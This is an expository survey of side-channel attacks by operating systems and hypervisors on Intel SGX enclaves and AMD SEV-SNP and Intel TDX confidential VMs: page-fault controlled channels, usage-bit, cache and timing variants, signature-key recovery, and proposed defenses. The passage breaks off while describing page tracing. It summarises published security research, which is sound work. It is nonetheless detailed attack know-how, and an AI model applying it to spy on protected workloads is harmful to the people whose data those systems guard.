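# Attacks on secure enclaves by the operating system and hypervisor through page tables, interrupts and single-stepping

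## What an enclave protects and what the host still controls

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a computer whose memory the processor makes inaccessible to all other software on the machine, including the operating system. Cloud customers use TEEs to process secret data on computers that belong to someone else. Without a TEE, the computer's owner can read everything, because the operating system, which allocates memory and processor time to programs, can read any program's memory. Rented servers usually also have a hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones and can read all of their memory. A TEE prevents the host, the party that runs the machine and controls both of these layers, from reading the protected memory. The host still manages memory and can interrupt programs, and since 2015 researchers have used those two powers to build a family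 of attacks that recover secrets without reading the protected memory directly.

There are two kinds of trusted execution environment (TEE). An enclave is a protected region inside a program, and the main technology for it is Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM) is an entire virtual computer, including its operating system, protected from the hypervisor beneath it. AMD's version is Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP), and Intel's is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX).

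### What a TEE promises

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) lists three guarantees for AMD's design, and SGX and TDX offer close equivalents. The first is confidentiality. The processor encrypts everything it sends to main memory, using a key that the host's software never holds. Unencrypted data exists only on the chip, in its registers and caches.

The second protection is integrity. AMD (2020), in the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP, defines it as a guarantee that when a virtual machine reads a private page of its memory, it gets either the value it last wrote there or an exception, which is an error event in place of the data. A hostile hypervisor therefore cannot change what a page holds, but it can still make the page unreachable.

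The third guarantee, attestation, lets a remote party check what is running. As the TEE starts, the hardware computes a cryptographic hash of its initial code and data and signs a report containing that hash, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The remote party checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. The report also covers the hardware's version and security patch level (Kisand and Randmets, 2025, *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX*). Attestation relies on an honest, uncompromised manufacturer and on sound firmware. Researchers have already extracted the root secret behind attestation from first-generation SEV-SNP chips, which makes forged reports possible on those chips. Even a genuine report establishes only what Asad and colleagues call "identity, not behavior", so a program with a back door still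 gets a valid report.

None of the three technologies guarantees that the protected program will run. The host can deny it resources, pause it or shut it down.

### One address translation

Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical addresses through a page table. For each page, usually a block of 4,096 bytes, the table records where the page is in physical memory and whether the program may read, write or execute it. Two more bits record whether the program has used the page and whether it has changed it.

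In the hexadecimal address 402A10, the last three digits, A10, give a position within a page, and 402 is the page number. If the page table maps page 402 to physical page 9C7, the data is at physical address 9C7A10. If the table marks page 402 as absent or forbids this kind of access, the processor raises a page fault. It stops the program at that instruction and passes control to the operating system, which normally repairs the entry (by fetching the page back from disk, for example) and lets the program retry the instruction.

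Under SGX, the host's operating system manages the page tables for enclaves, but the processor keeps a separate record of which enclave owns each protected page and at which virtual address the page belongs. It blocks any translation that conflicts with this record, so a hostile operating system cannot swap the addresses of two enclave pages. The operating system can still mark a page absent and wait for the enclave to fault on it. SGX clears the low 12 bits of the address it reports in such a fault, so the host learns which page the enclave tried to access but not which byte.

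Memory addresses in a virtual machine are translated twice. The operating system inside the machine, called the guest, keeps a page table that maps virtual addresses to what the guest treats as physical addresses. A second set of tables, the nested page tables, maps those to real physical addresses, and in SEV-SNP the hypervisor writes these tables. The processor also needs the nested page tables to find the guest's own tables, because those are stored in guest memory. If both sets of tables have four levels, one memory access can require up to 24 reads of table entries, though the processor caches recent translations to avoid most of them.

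With encryption alone, a hypervisor could still abuse the second stage of address translation, for instance by pointing the guest at an old copy of a page. To prevent this, AMD added the Reverse Map Table, which has one entry for each page of memory that virtual machines may use. Each entry records the page's owner and the one guest address at which it belongs, and the processor checks it at the end of each translation. The guest must also approve every new page with an instruction that only it can use. The hypervisor still writes the nested tables, but a false entry causes an exception instead of giving the guest the wrong data.

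Intel went further with TDX and removed the hypervisor's direct control over the second-stage table for private memory. The TDX module, which is software that Intel writes and signs, sits between the hypervisor and the guest. It runs in its own processor mode, which Intel (2026) calls Secure Arbitration Mode, and has one programming interface for the hypervisor and another for the guest (Intel, 2024). To add, block or remove a page, the hypervisor calls the module, which checks the request before editing the table. The hypervisor keeps direct control only over memory that the guest deliberately shares with the outside. The module can refuse a forged mapping, but it has to grant ordinary requests because the hypervisor must be able to take pages back to run a server.

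| | Intel SGX | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it encloses | Part of one program | A whole virtual machine | A whole virtual machine |
| Who writes the first-stage page table | The host's operating system | The guest | The guest |
| Who writes the second-stage table | No second stage on a plain machine | The hypervisor; the processor checks each translation | The TDX module, at the hypervisor's request |
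| Who takes over first at an interruption | The host's operating system | The hypervisor | The TDX module, then the hypervisor |

### One interruption

An interrupt is a signal that makes the processor stop its current work and run a handler, a short routine in the operating system or hypervisor. Disks and network cards send interrupts, and so does the timer that an operating system uses to take the processor back from a program whose turn is over.

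When the timer fires while an enclave is running, the processor finishes the current instruction and saves the enclave's registers in the enclave's protected memory. It then fills the registers with dummy values and starts the operating system's handler. Intel calls this sequence an asynchronous enclave exit. When the handler finishes, it returns to a fixed point in the unprotected part of the program, where a special instruction reloads the saved registers and the enclave resumes where it stopped. In the original SGX design, the enclave's code plays no part in this process and isn't notified of it.

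Asad and colleagues describe the same process for SEV-SNP as a loop. The hypervisor executes the VMRUN instruction, and the guest runs at nearly full speed until an interrupt, a page fault in the nested tables or a device operation forces an exit. The hardware encrypts the guest's registers into a save area, writes a code for the exit reason where the hypervisor can read it, and returns control to the hypervisor, which deals with the cause and executes VMRUN again. The same value at the same memory location always encrypts to the same ciphertext, so a hypervisor could still notice when a register had not changed. AMD's guidance describes an optional protection that scrambles register values differently at every automatic exit before saving them.

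When a TDX guest exits, the TDX module saves and clears the guest's state before the hypervisor gets control. The hypervisor must then call the module to resume the guest. Intel can therefore use the module to check for suspicious patterns of interruption, which AMD's design doesn't allow.

In all three cases, the host sees when an exit happened and roughly why. A protected program cannot treat interruptions alone as a sign of attack, because they happen constantly on a busy server during normal operation.

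### What stays in the host's hands

Some of the host's remaining powers follow from the two walks above. The host chooses which physical memory backs each page and can withdraw a page at any moment. It also decides when the protected program runs, on which processor core, and what else runs next to it. It sets the timer and can send interrupts whenever it chooses, including ones that no device raised. AMD treats part of this as a feature, because a hypervisor must always be able to regain control of the machine, "e.g., via a physical timer interrupt". Otherwise, a misbehaving guest could take over the server.

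The host also configures the processor. It can change the clock speed, turn off prefetching, and read many of the performance counters. On modern server chips, it can also divide the cache and memory bandwidth among tenants. Researchers at Graz University of Technology, the CISPA Helmholtz Center and Fraunhofer have shown that a malicious hypervisor can use these cache and bandwidth controls to spy on SEV-SNP guests, which AMD acknowledges in *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* (2026).

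The host can also restart the program as often as it likes, with the same input each time if the host supplies the input. Most measurements are noisy, but averaging over n independent runs reduces random error by a factor of √n, so a hundred runs cut it to a tenth. To limit these repetitions, the program could count its own starts and stop after a few, but this requires a trustworthy counter that the host can't tamper with. Without one, the program has to store the count outside its own memory, where the host can replace it with an older copy.

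### Side channels, and how finely the host can see

A side channel is a way to learn a secret indirectly, from traces that a computation leaves, such as its running time or the memory addresses it accesses. Kisand and Randmets write that SGX protects the contents of memory cryptographically but does not hide which locations a program reads and writes.

How much such a channel reveals depends on its spatial and temporal resolution. Spatial resolution is how finely the observer sees memory. Someone who watches page faults sees accesses to 4,096-byte pages, while someone who watches the processor's cache can see accesses to 64-byte lines. Temporal resolution is how often the observer can look. If a processor executes three billion instructions a second and a timer interrupts it a thousand times a second, three million instructions run between observations, and whole loops go unseen. An attacker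 who can interrupt the program after every instruction, a technique known as single-stepping, doesn't miss those loops, and even a coarse view of memory then becomes informative.

The standard defense is constant-time code, whose instructions and memory accesses do not depend on secret data. Suppose a program must pick a or b according to a secret bit s. Ordinary code jumps to one of two places, and an observer who can tell which place it jumped to learns s. A constant-time version first builds a mask m, all ones if s is 1 and all zeros if s is 0, and then computes (a AND m) OR (b AND NOT m). It executes the same instructions and accesses the same memory either way. Developers of cryptographic libraries write much of their key-handling code in this style because, as Kisand and Randmets point out, even a partial leak of a key can lead to total compromise. They say that general data-processing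 algorithms are often hard to protect and that the protection can slow them down considerably, so most software that people put into a TEE is not constant-time.

### What the vendors leave out of their promises

A threat model is a vendor's statement of which attackers and attacks a product should withstand. Intel's page for SGX developers says that an enclave stays protected even when the operating system and hypervisor are compromised, but it also says that SGX "is not designed to handle side channel attacks or reverse engineering" and that developers are responsible for building enclaves that resist them.

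AMD's white paper is more specific. It lists three kinds of side channel that no generation of SEV up to SEV-SNP mitigates: shared structures such as caches, the hypervisor's tracking of a guest's accesses through the page tables, and performance counters. AMD also excludes fingerprinting (working out from such traces what software a guest is running) because it says the data are usually more sensitive than the identity of the code. This is reasonable unless the code's path depends on the data, because the trace then reveals the data too. AMD recommends constant-time code for such cases, and in May 2026 it gave the same advice about the cache and bandwidth controls, which it ruled out of scope under the 2020 white paper.

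Kisand and Randmets judge that most attack routes known from SGX remain relevant to TDX. Both vendors also exclude attacks that tamper with the running hardware. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position after researchers read memory traffic on recent Xeon servers with a device inserted on the memory bus.

Vendors sometimes fix weaknesses that they consider out of scope, but customers have no guarantee that they will fix the next one. Asad and colleagues report that current AMD chips can hide even the encrypted memory from the hypervisor, which closes a side channel that earlier attacks had exploited.

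### When the host is a state

Governments that agreed to limit some kinds of AI development might use TEEs to check compliance. Attested code would report on the work that a data center does, so the other side would not have to see the models or data. The machines would presumably be in the state under inspection, the host state, and the verifier would depend on the TEEs' reports. A cloud customer worries about a rogue administrator or a break-in, and the provider has its contracts and reputation to lose. The host state would install the operating system and hypervisor itself. It could rewrite them and repeat an experiment for months on identical hardware, and no higher authority in the country would stop it. Asad and colleagues note that under SEV-SNP's threat model, the customer distrusts the cloud company as operator of the hypervisor but trusts it as keeper of the physical machine. That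 distinction is hard to maintain when a state has both roles.

### The end of SGX

The choice of technology for any such scheme is narrowing. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel announced on October 9, 2026 that its Diamond Rapids server processors will be the last to support SGX, and that its confidential computing work will concentrate on TDX. Intel will support existing SGX platforms into the early 2030s. This reverses the position Intel took after dropping SGX from chips for personal computers, when it described its server line as "full steam ahead" with the technology. *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo* (Roach, 2026) reports that Diamond Rapids is not due until 2027, so new SGX machines will keep arriving for some time.

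Convenience explains much of the shift from SGX enclaves to confidential VMs. Antipov (2026), in *Конец эпохи SGX* ("The end of the SGX era"), notes that developers must adapt a program to SGX and separate the part to protect, whereas TDX runs existing software without deep changes. Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud and other cloud services already offer TDX. An enclave can be small enough to audit line by line, but a confidential VM typically contains a full Linux kernel and many third-party programs, and Kisand and Randmets consider its attack surface usually larger and harder to audit. An inspectorate planning for the 2030s would have to work with this larger body of code, and the host would still assign the VM's memory and be able to interrupt it at will.

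## Controlled channels: reading an enclave's secrets from its page accesses

The first attacks on enclaves used the host's control of memory. In 2015, Xu, Cui and Peinado showed in *Controlled-Channel Attacks* that an operating system could recover whole documents from a protected program by making it fault on chosen pages and recording the order of the faults. They called this a controlled channel, a side channel in which the attacker uses its system privileges to cause the events it observes, so the channel has little or no noise.

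According to *Autarky* (Orenbach, Baumann and Silberstein, 2020), a controlled-channel attack requires a noise-free signal that reveals page accesses and a way for the host to stop and resume the program without the program detecting it. SGX provides both, because the host edits the page table and SGX does not notify an enclave of interruptions. Intel's architecture specification guarantees this behavior, so the attack works across processor generations. Attacks on caches or speculative execution instead depend on unpublished details of a particular chip.

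A conventional cache attacker is an ordinary program that shares a processor with its victim. It fills part of the cache with its own data, waits, and times how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read suggests that the victim displaced the data, but other programs, interrupts and context switches displace data too, and the attacker controls none of them, so it has to average over many runs. According to Xu and colleagues, this is why such attacks mostly targeted cryptographic keys, since a cryptographic program can be made to repeat the same operation on the same secret many times. The difference between cache attacks and page-fault attacks is smaller when the cache attacker is also the host. In *Leaky Cauldron on the Dark Land* (2017), Wang, Chen and colleagues used the cache to recover a 403-bit private key from an enclave during a single decryption, with an error rate of 2.3%.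 The processor reports every page fault to the host, so observing page faults introduces no such errors.

Controlled channels also differ from Iago attacks, in which a hostile operating system returns false answers to a program's requests. A program might ask for new memory, receive an address that overlaps memory it already uses, and so corrupt its own data. A program can defend itself by making fewer requests and checking each answer. Those checks don't stop a controlled channel, because the host answers every request correctly and the program produces the right output.

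### From page numbers to functions

Xu and colleagues explain the attack with a function that greets a user. It calls one of two other functions to compose the message, depending on whether the user is male or female. If these two functions are on different pages, the host can mark both pages inaccessible and let the program run. When the program calls either function, the processor raises a page fault, and the host learns from the page number which function was called, and therefore the user's gender. The host then makes the page accessible and resumes the program, which prints the correct greeting.

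Data accesses leak in the same way. In a second example, a function counts logins by gender, using a separate counter for each. If the counters are on different pages, each fault reveals one user's gender, and the number of faults on each page gives the total for that gender.

Several functions usually share a page, and SGX hides the position within the page, so one fault does not show which function the program called. Xu and colleagues solved this by also looking at the pages accessed before the fault. Suppose functions A and B are both on page 7, and the program calls A only from page 3 and B only from page 5. Then the sequence 3, 7 means A and the sequence 5, 7 means B. If the program calls both functions from page 3, the host looks back one page further and may find that 2, 3, 7 always means A and 4, 3, 7 always means B.

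The attacker finds these sequences in advance by running its own copy of the program outside the enclave, where it can see full addresses. It records every fault, then reduces the addresses to page numbers to get the trace the host would see in a real attack. For each point where the program reached the target function f, the attacker looks for the smallest k such that the last k page numbers lead only to f throughout the recorded traces. In the experiments, k was usually 2 or 3. The method depends on the test runs, because a path that no test input exercised might produce the same sequence but lead somewhere else. It also takes manual work on each program, and the attacker must know exactly which version the enclave is running.

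During the attack, the host tracks only the relevant pages. At each fault, it logs the page, restores access to it, and blocks access to the previous one, so that returning to the earlier page will fault again. Some instructions need two pages at once, such as those that copy data between pages. These would fault on the two pages alternately forever, so the host allows access to both when it detects the alternation.

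Loading a program at random addresses, a common protection against other attacks, did little to prevent this one. In tests on Windows, Xu and colleagues used the first two page faults in each library to identify every library that the target programs loaded.

### A book, a dictionary and some photographs

Xu and colleagues attacked two research systems that shield unmodified programs from the operating system. Haven runs Windows programs inside an SGX enclave. InkTag protects Linux programs with a trusted hypervisor instead of special hardware. On both systems, they ran three widely used libraries and tried to recover the data from a single run of each.

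The FreeType library draws text on a screen. A TrueType font describes each character as a list of lines and curves, so the library follows a different path through its code to draw a "g" than to draw an "l". The host counted the faults on a few chosen code pages during each call to the drawing function and identified the character from the count. In all ten runs, the host exactly recovered the test document, a 213,087-byte file of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*.

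The spell checker Hunspell loads its dictionary into a hash table, which scatters the words over many pages. Looking up a word touches the same data pages in the same order as inserting it did. The host knew the order of the dictionary, so it recorded the page sequence for each word during loading and matched later lookups against that record. More than 75% of the dictionary's words had a unique sequence, and no sequence matched more than ten words. Where several words matched, a statistical model of English chose the most likely one. The host recovered 88.8% of the book's words exactly on Haven and 90.0% on InkTag, up from about 64% and 68% without the language model. Most of the remaining words had only lost a prefix or suffix. The text stayed readable despite errors such as "the wine fairy of grill" for "the winged fairies of Grimm".

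Libjpeg decodes photographs in blocks of eight by eight pixels. Its decoding function fits on a single code page and calls no other function, so an attacker learns nothing about the picture from code faults. However, the function takes a shortcut for any row or column without variation, and the shortcut touches data pages far less often than the full calculation. The number of data faults therefore shows how much detail a block contains. When the team drew one pixel for each block, shaded by its fault count, the result resembled an outline drawing of the photograph. The quality varied across the 18 test images, but the main features were easy to recognize in most of them.

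| Library | What the host recovered | Slowdown on Haven | Slowdown on InkTag |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeType | The complete text of a book | 3.7 times | 32 times |
| Hunspell | 88.8% (Haven) and 90.0% (InkTag) of the words | 25 times | 100 times |
| Libjpeg, 562 KB photograph | An outline of the picture | 210 times | 355 times |

The slowdowns come almost entirely from handling faults. FreeType faulted 28.9 million times on Haven at about 0.49 microseconds each, which accounts for the 14 seconds the attack added to a five-second run. On InkTag each fault took about ten times as long, because the operating system had to make every page-table change through the hypervisor.

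Xu and colleagues argued that a cloud customer might not notice the slowdown, because network delays could hide it. Drawing 5 KB of text, roughly a screenful, took 0.52 seconds under attack on Haven and 0.18 seconds without it. But they ran Haven on a desktop computer without SGX and did not model the time that SGX would add to each fault. When Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on a real SGX processor with their own code, it slowed FreeType by a factor of 252 and Hunspell by a factor of 1,215. Some of that gap may come from differences in the code, since Xu's team had built an unusually fast fault handler. Even so, delays of that size would be hard for a customer to miss.

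### Cryptographic keys

Cryptographic code can also leak secrets through page faults, even though much of it is written to resist side channels. Shinde, Chua and colleagues (2015), in *Preventing Your Faults from Telling Your Secrets*, examined 24 routines in Libgcrypt and OpenSSL, two common cryptographic libraries. Ten routines leaked through page faults with both compilers the team tried. Across the leaking routines, the host learned 27% of the secret bits on average, and in some cases all of them. SGX processors were not yet available, so the team used an emulator of a similar design.

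The average covers two very different groups. Ciphers that look up values in tables lost between 1% and 14% of their secret bits. For example, Libgcrypt's version of AES, the most widely used cipher, combines a byte of the key with a byte of the message and uses the result as a position in a table of 256 entries. In the compiled program, two such tables crossed a page boundary, with the first 28 entries on one page and the other 228 on the next. A fault on the first page cuts the possible values of that key byte from 256 to 28, revealing log₂(256/28), or about 3.2 bits. Over repeated runs with different messages, the host could learn at least 25 bits of the key from the first round of encryption. OpenSSL's AES did not leak, because its tables did not cross a page boundary in this way.

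Public-key routines leaked between 59% and 100% of their secret bits. The worst case was EdDSA, a digital signature scheme. To sign a message, the program picks a secret number r, called the session key, and multiplies a fixed point on an elliptic curve by it. The usual method doubles the running result for each bit of r and, if the bit is 1, also adds the fixed point. When the doubling and adding functions are on different pages, the host sees "double, add" for a 1 and "double" for a 0, so "double, add, double, double, add" reveals the bits 101.

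An attacker who learns the session key can calculate the signer's permanent private key, even though the session key is used only once. A signature contains a public value S = r + h·d, where r is the session key, d is the private key, h is a hash that anyone can compute, and the arithmetic is modulo a public number. The attacker can therefore calculate d = (S − r)/h and forge signatures.

Shinde and colleagues also measured how closely page faults let the host follow a program. An x86 instruction needs at most three pages, so the host can keep only those pages available and force a fault whenever the program needs another. In standard Linux programs, about one memory access in ten moved to a new page. The host could therefore interrupt a program roughly every ten instructions without a timer.

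### Page accesses without page faults

By 2017 researchers had proposed several ways to hide page faults from the host. Two teams then showed independently that the host can track an enclave's page accesses without page faults, by reading other traces the processor leaves when it translates an address.

One trace of an enclave's page accesses is the pair of bits in each page-table entry that mark the page as accessed or changed. Van Bulck, Weichbrodt and colleagues confirmed in *Telling Your Secrets Without Page Faults* that the processor updates both bits while an enclave is running. The host can clear the bits, let the enclave run, and check them again to see which pages it used, without causing a page fault.

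The processor caches recent address translations in the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). While a page's translation is cached, the processor does not consult the page table again, so a second visit to that page leaves no trace in the table. The host can empty the TLB by interrupting the enclave, because SGX clears it at every exit. In Van Bulck's attack, a spying program on another processor core watches the page-table entry for one "trigger" page and sends an interrupt as soon as the enclave accesses that page.

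The enclave keeps running until the interrupt arrives, and in one test it executed about 430 trivial instructions in that time. The host therefore learns which pages the enclave has used since the last interrupt, but not the exact order of the accesses. This is often enough to recover a secret. In the signature example, the host can use the doubling function's page as the trigger and check at each interrupt whether the enclave has also accessed the adding function's page. If it has, the bit is 1.

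With this method, Van Bulck and colleagues recovered all 512 bits of an EdDSA session key from Libgcrypt, using about 40,000 interrupts. They also broke a hardened routine in an older version of the library. That routine always performed the addition, but a short branch then decided whether to keep the result, and the branch touched different pages depending on the bit. Libgcrypt's developers had since removed the branch, but the signing code didn't use the hardened routine for session keys until a patch from Van Bulck's team in version 1.7.7.

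Hiding the usage bits would not close the channel. The page table is in ordinary memory, so when the processor reads an entry, the entry is copied into the data cache. The host can flush the entry and use timing to tell whether the processor has read it since. Eight entries share one cache line, so the host learns only which group of eight pages was accessed. Van Bulck's team still recovered 485 of the 512 key bits from one run, with about 130,000 interrupts.

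Wang and colleagues tried to make the attack harder to notice. They compared three ways of stealing the same kind of key from Libgcrypt. Page faults caused about 71,000 enclave exits, and watching the usage bits caused about 33,000. The third method measured the time between visits to two pages to distinguish a doubling, which took about 19,700 processor cycles, from an addition, which took about 27,900. It caused only about 1,300 exits, fewer than the 1,500 or more that occur when the same program runs without being attacked.

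The quieter methods sometimes recover less. For Hunspell, the usage bits uniquely identified 73% of dictionary words, compared with 83% for page faults, but they slowed the program by a factor of 5 rather than 1,215. For FreeType, timing identified 70% of characters and slowed the program by 16%, while page faults had recovered all the text. In another variant, Wang and colleagues used Intel's Hyper-Threading to run their own program on the same processor core as the enclave, and pushed the enclave's entries out of the shared translation buffer without sending any interrupts. They recovered the exact set of pages for 88 of 100 spell-checked words.

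These attacks fit the definition of a controlled channel to different degrees. Reading the usage bits is as free of noise as watching faults, and the host still decides when the enclave must consult the page table again. The timing and cache versions make some errors, but one run can still reveal most of a key. All of these attacks depend on the host's control of the page table, so a defense that deals only with faults leaves the channel open.

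Defenses that look for an unusual number of interruptions have a similar weakness. Déjà Vu, published in 2017, has an enclave time its own execution with a clock that the host cannot stop without being detected. Van Bulck and colleagues concede that it would probably detect their attack, which causes tens of thousands of interrupts. It is much less likely to detect Wang's timing method, which adds fewer exits than the program makes in normal operation.

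### Making every run touch the same pages

The most direct defense is to make a program's page accesses independent of its secrets. Shinde and colleagues built a compiler that does this by a method they call deterministic multiplexing. Wherever the program could take one of several paths, the compiled program copies the code for all of them onto one staging page and the data any of them might need onto another. It then runs the correct path from the first page and copies the data back. The host sees the same sequence of pages for every input because the choice between paths happens within one page.

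Across ten routines, the copying had an average overhead of 705 times and a worst overhead of 4,000 times, for the modular exponentiation behind RSA. These figures are lower bounds, because the team stopped the two slowest routines after ten hours, before they had finished. Programmers could greatly reduce the overhead by giving the compiler some manual help. For example, moving a lookup table so that it no longer crosses a page boundary removes most of the copying. After such changes, the worst overhead was 29%, and seven of the ten routines ran slightly faster than the originals.

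The method suits cryptography better than other software because it needs programs whose possible paths are all about equally long. Otherwise, the running time would reveal which path the program took. Shinde and colleagues did not apply the defense to FreeType, Hunspell and libjpeg, the three programs that had made the attack famous, because evening out their paths would have slowed them unacceptably even before any multiplexing.

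Van Bulck and colleagues list deterministic multiplexing among the defenses that their attacks bypass. This seems too strong, because a program that touches the same pages for every input also sets the same usage bits. Wang and colleagues make the better objection that the method hides nothing below the level of a page. Their timing attack works even when all the secret-dependent code is on one page, if the paths through it take different times. They also combined the processor's cache with the row structure of memory chips to observe single 64-byte lines inside an enclave. That attack was less reliable, detecting a chosen branch only 14.6% of the time, though with fewer than 1% false alarms. Van Bulck and colleagues nevertheless recommend automatic compiler defenses of this general kind for small enclaves that need the highest security.

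Shinde and colleagues also proposed a hardware change they called contractual execution. The enclave and the operating system would agree on which pages must stay in memory, and the processor would report any fault on those pages to the enclave. The enclave could then continue with a dummy computation to hide where the fault occurred. The average overhead in emulation was 6.8%. The change would stop attacks that rely on faults, but the host could still read the usage bits.

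Intel revised SGX so that the processor could record page faults in the enclave's own memory. The record alone does not help much, because the host can resume the enclave without letting it check the record. Shih, Lee and colleagues (2017) found in *T-SGX* that the host can also overwrite the record with a second, deliberately malformed interrupt.

### Hiding faults inside transactions

Shih and colleagues looked for a way to hide page faults from the operating system on existing processors. They used Transactional Synchronization Extensions (TSX), an Intel feature designed to help parallel programs share data. TSX lets a program run a stretch of code as a transaction, so that either all of its changes to memory take effect or none do. If the transaction fails partway, the processor undoes the changes and jumps to fallback code that the program specified beforehand. A page fault inside a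 transaction makes it fail in this way, and the processor does not report the fault to the operating system.

T-SGX is a compiler that wraps an enclave's code in such transactions. It can't use one large transaction for the whole program, because the processor keeps the pending changes in its smallest cache and cancels the transaction if they no longer fit. Any timer interrupt also cancels the transaction. The compiler therefore splits the program into small blocks but makes each as large as it safely can, because starting and finishing each transaction takes about 200 processor cycles.

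The host can still see faults in the code that runs between transactions. T-SGX puts all of this code, along with the fallback code, on one page called the springboard. Every part of the program passes through this page, so the faults the host sees there don't reveal what the program is doing.

The fallback code cannot distinguish a page fault from an ordinary interrupt, so it retries the block in either case. It shuts the program down after too many consecutive failures; the limit is ten in the version that Van Bulck and colleagues describe. A host that makes a page inaccessible learns at most that the program needed that page before the program stops. To try again, the host needs the remote owner's permission to restart the enclave.

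The protection increased running time by 50% on a standard set of benchmarks. On FreeType, Hunspell and libjpeg, it increased running time by 40% and memory use by 30%, without changes to their source code. These overheads were far lower than those of unassisted multiplexing, and the protection covered the programs that multiplexing could not.

Within the year, attacks that read the usage bits bypassed T-SGX. The processor still reads the page table during a transaction, and Wang and colleagues note that Intel does not guarantee in its manual that a transaction will be cancelled when this changes a usage bit. The host can therefore see the access without receiving a fault. The host must interrupt the enclave to observe repeated visits to a page, but T-SGX tolerates up to ten failures in a row for each block, and Van Bulck and colleagues argue that their attack stays below that limit. T-SGX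 also depends entirely on TSX, which Intel has since disabled on many processors.

### Letting the enclave manage its own pages

A more thorough remedy is to remove the enclave's page table from the host's control. Sanctum, a research processor, gives each enclave a private page table in its own memory. Van Bulck and colleagues doubted that this would work for SGX, because a cloud provider must be able to move memory quickly between customers. On a machine with a hypervisor, a private page table would also leave the second-stage page table under the hypervisor's control. The hypervisor can use that table to trace page accesses, including those of confidential VMs.

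Orenbach and colleagues proposed a smaller change, Autarky, which leaves the page table with the operating system but alters how the processor uses it in three ways. The processor reports the same address to the operating system for every enclave fault, so the host can detect the fault but not identify the page. It does not resume the enclave until the enclave's own fault handler has run. It also treats any page whose usage bits are clear as inaccessible, so a host that clears the bits to watch for a change causes a fault, which the enclave detects.

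An enclave that fits in protected memory can then keep all its sensitive pages loaded and treat any fault on them as an attack. Larger enclaves are harder to protect, because they must move pages in and out of memory during normal work, and the host sees which pages move. In Autarky the enclave decides on these moves itself, a technique called self-paging, and it can follow one of three policies:

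- The strongest is oblivious RAM, which keeps reshuffling stored data so that the locations a program accesses reveal nothing about what it wanted. It needs recompiled software and is the slowest of the three in most uses.
- Page clusters are groups of pages that always move together. The host learns that the enclave needed something in the group but not which page. With ten pages to a cluster and 256-byte items spread evenly, it has a 0.6% chance of guessing the right item.
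- A limit on the rate of faults works with unmodified programs but only bounds the leak. It slowed 14 benchmark programs by 6% on average.

Orenbach and colleagues estimate an overhead of 0.07%, when there is no paging, on the benchmarks that T-SGX had slowed by 50%. FreeType did not slow down. Hunspell, loaded with 15 dictionaries so that it no longer fitted in protected memory, dropped from 16,000 to 12,800 words a second, and libjpeg dropped from 38.7 to 32.6 megabytes a second on a very large image.

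All of these figures are estimates for a processor that did not exist. The team ran its software on an ordinary SGX laptop to estimate the overhead, and the prototype remained open to the attack. Even with the proposed design, a host that withdraws a set of pages can tell from the enclave's shutdown that the program needed one of them. Orenbach and colleagues also excluded cache attacks from their threat model, including the one that reveals which page-table entries the processor has read, so the method that gave Van Bulck's team 485 of 512 key bits could still work.

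Intel is phasing out SGX, so it has little reason to rework how SGX handles memory. But it has added AEX-Notify, a feature that resembles one part of Autarky. AEX-Notify lets an enclave run protective code each time it resumes after an interruption, and TLBlur, a later software defense, uses it to hide page accesses on existing processors.

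## Page tracing of confidential virtual machines

The guest in a confidential VM writes its own page table, but the host can still unmap a page in the second translation, from guest-physical to host-physical addresses, and wait for the guest to fault on it. The fault reports a guest-physical page, but the host does not know in advance what that page holds. Under SGX, the host loaded the enclave itself and knew which function was on a given page. In a confidential VM, the guest's kernel may put the same function on any free guest-physical page, so the host has to find out which one.

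*Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel*, a forum post from the blockchain company Flashbots, calls this extra step the only difference between TDX and SGX as it was in 2015. To prepare the attack, the host in the post's example runs the program with known inputs and notes which guest-physical pages fault for each, as Xu and colleagues did.

### Withdrawing a page

On SEV-SNP, the hypervisor writes the second-stage page tables. Asad and colleagues explain that the guest can change its own page tables without causing an exit, and that the processor calls the hypervisor only when the second translation fails. To trace a guest's page accesses, the hypervisor clears the permission bits for selected pages so that this translation fails. The Reverse Map Table does not prevent this because it checks for false mappings, not withdrawn permissions. Each fault reveals which page the guest needed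 and whether it was reading, writing or executing.

On TDX, the TDX module holds the second-stage table for private memory, so the hypervisor cannot clear bits in it. But the hypervisor can get the same effect through two calls to the module. The block call makes a range of guest-physical pages unreachable, and the unblock call restores them. Hypervisors need these calls to swap memory out or move a running VM to another machine, because the guest must not use a page while the hypervisor is working on it.

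After blocking a page, the host must also remove the old translation, which a processor core may still have in its TLB. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how this is done. The module keeps a counter for each VM, and each core keeps its own copy. The hypervisor raises the counter and forces the VM's cores to exit. When a core re-enters the VM, its copy no longer matches the counter, so it discards its cached translations.

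The next time the guest touches a blocked page, it exits, and the module passes the page's address to the hypervisor. The hypervisor then unblocks that page and blocks the page accessed before it, as Xu and colleagues did on SGX, and so builds an ordered list of page accesses. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2026) calls the method SEPTrace, after Intel's name for the tables, Secure Extended Page Tables. Google's 2023 security review of TDX had already listed blocked pages as a possible way to observe a guest, but the reviewers had no TDX hardware to test it on.

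The hypervisor can also use the module to merge 512 ordinary pages into one 2-megabyte page, or to split a large page again. A VM with 8 gigabytes of memory has about two million ordinary pages but only 4,096 large ones, so the hypervisor can search much faster by finding the interesting large pages first and splitting only those.

### Recovering a secret program

In *Lost in the Pages*, Berthilsson and Gehrmann (2025) used page faults on SEV-SNP to steal a program's code. A customer can load a secret algorithm into a confidential VM over an encrypted connection, so the host never sees the file. In this study, an open-source interpreter ran a secret program in WebAssembly, a portable format whose first version has 172 instructions, called opcodes.

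An interpreter runs a short routine of processor instructions for each opcode. Adding two numbers, for example, takes eight instructions. An attacker who controls the host therefore sees several memory accesses for every opcode and can use the interpreter's source code to learn what those accesses mean.

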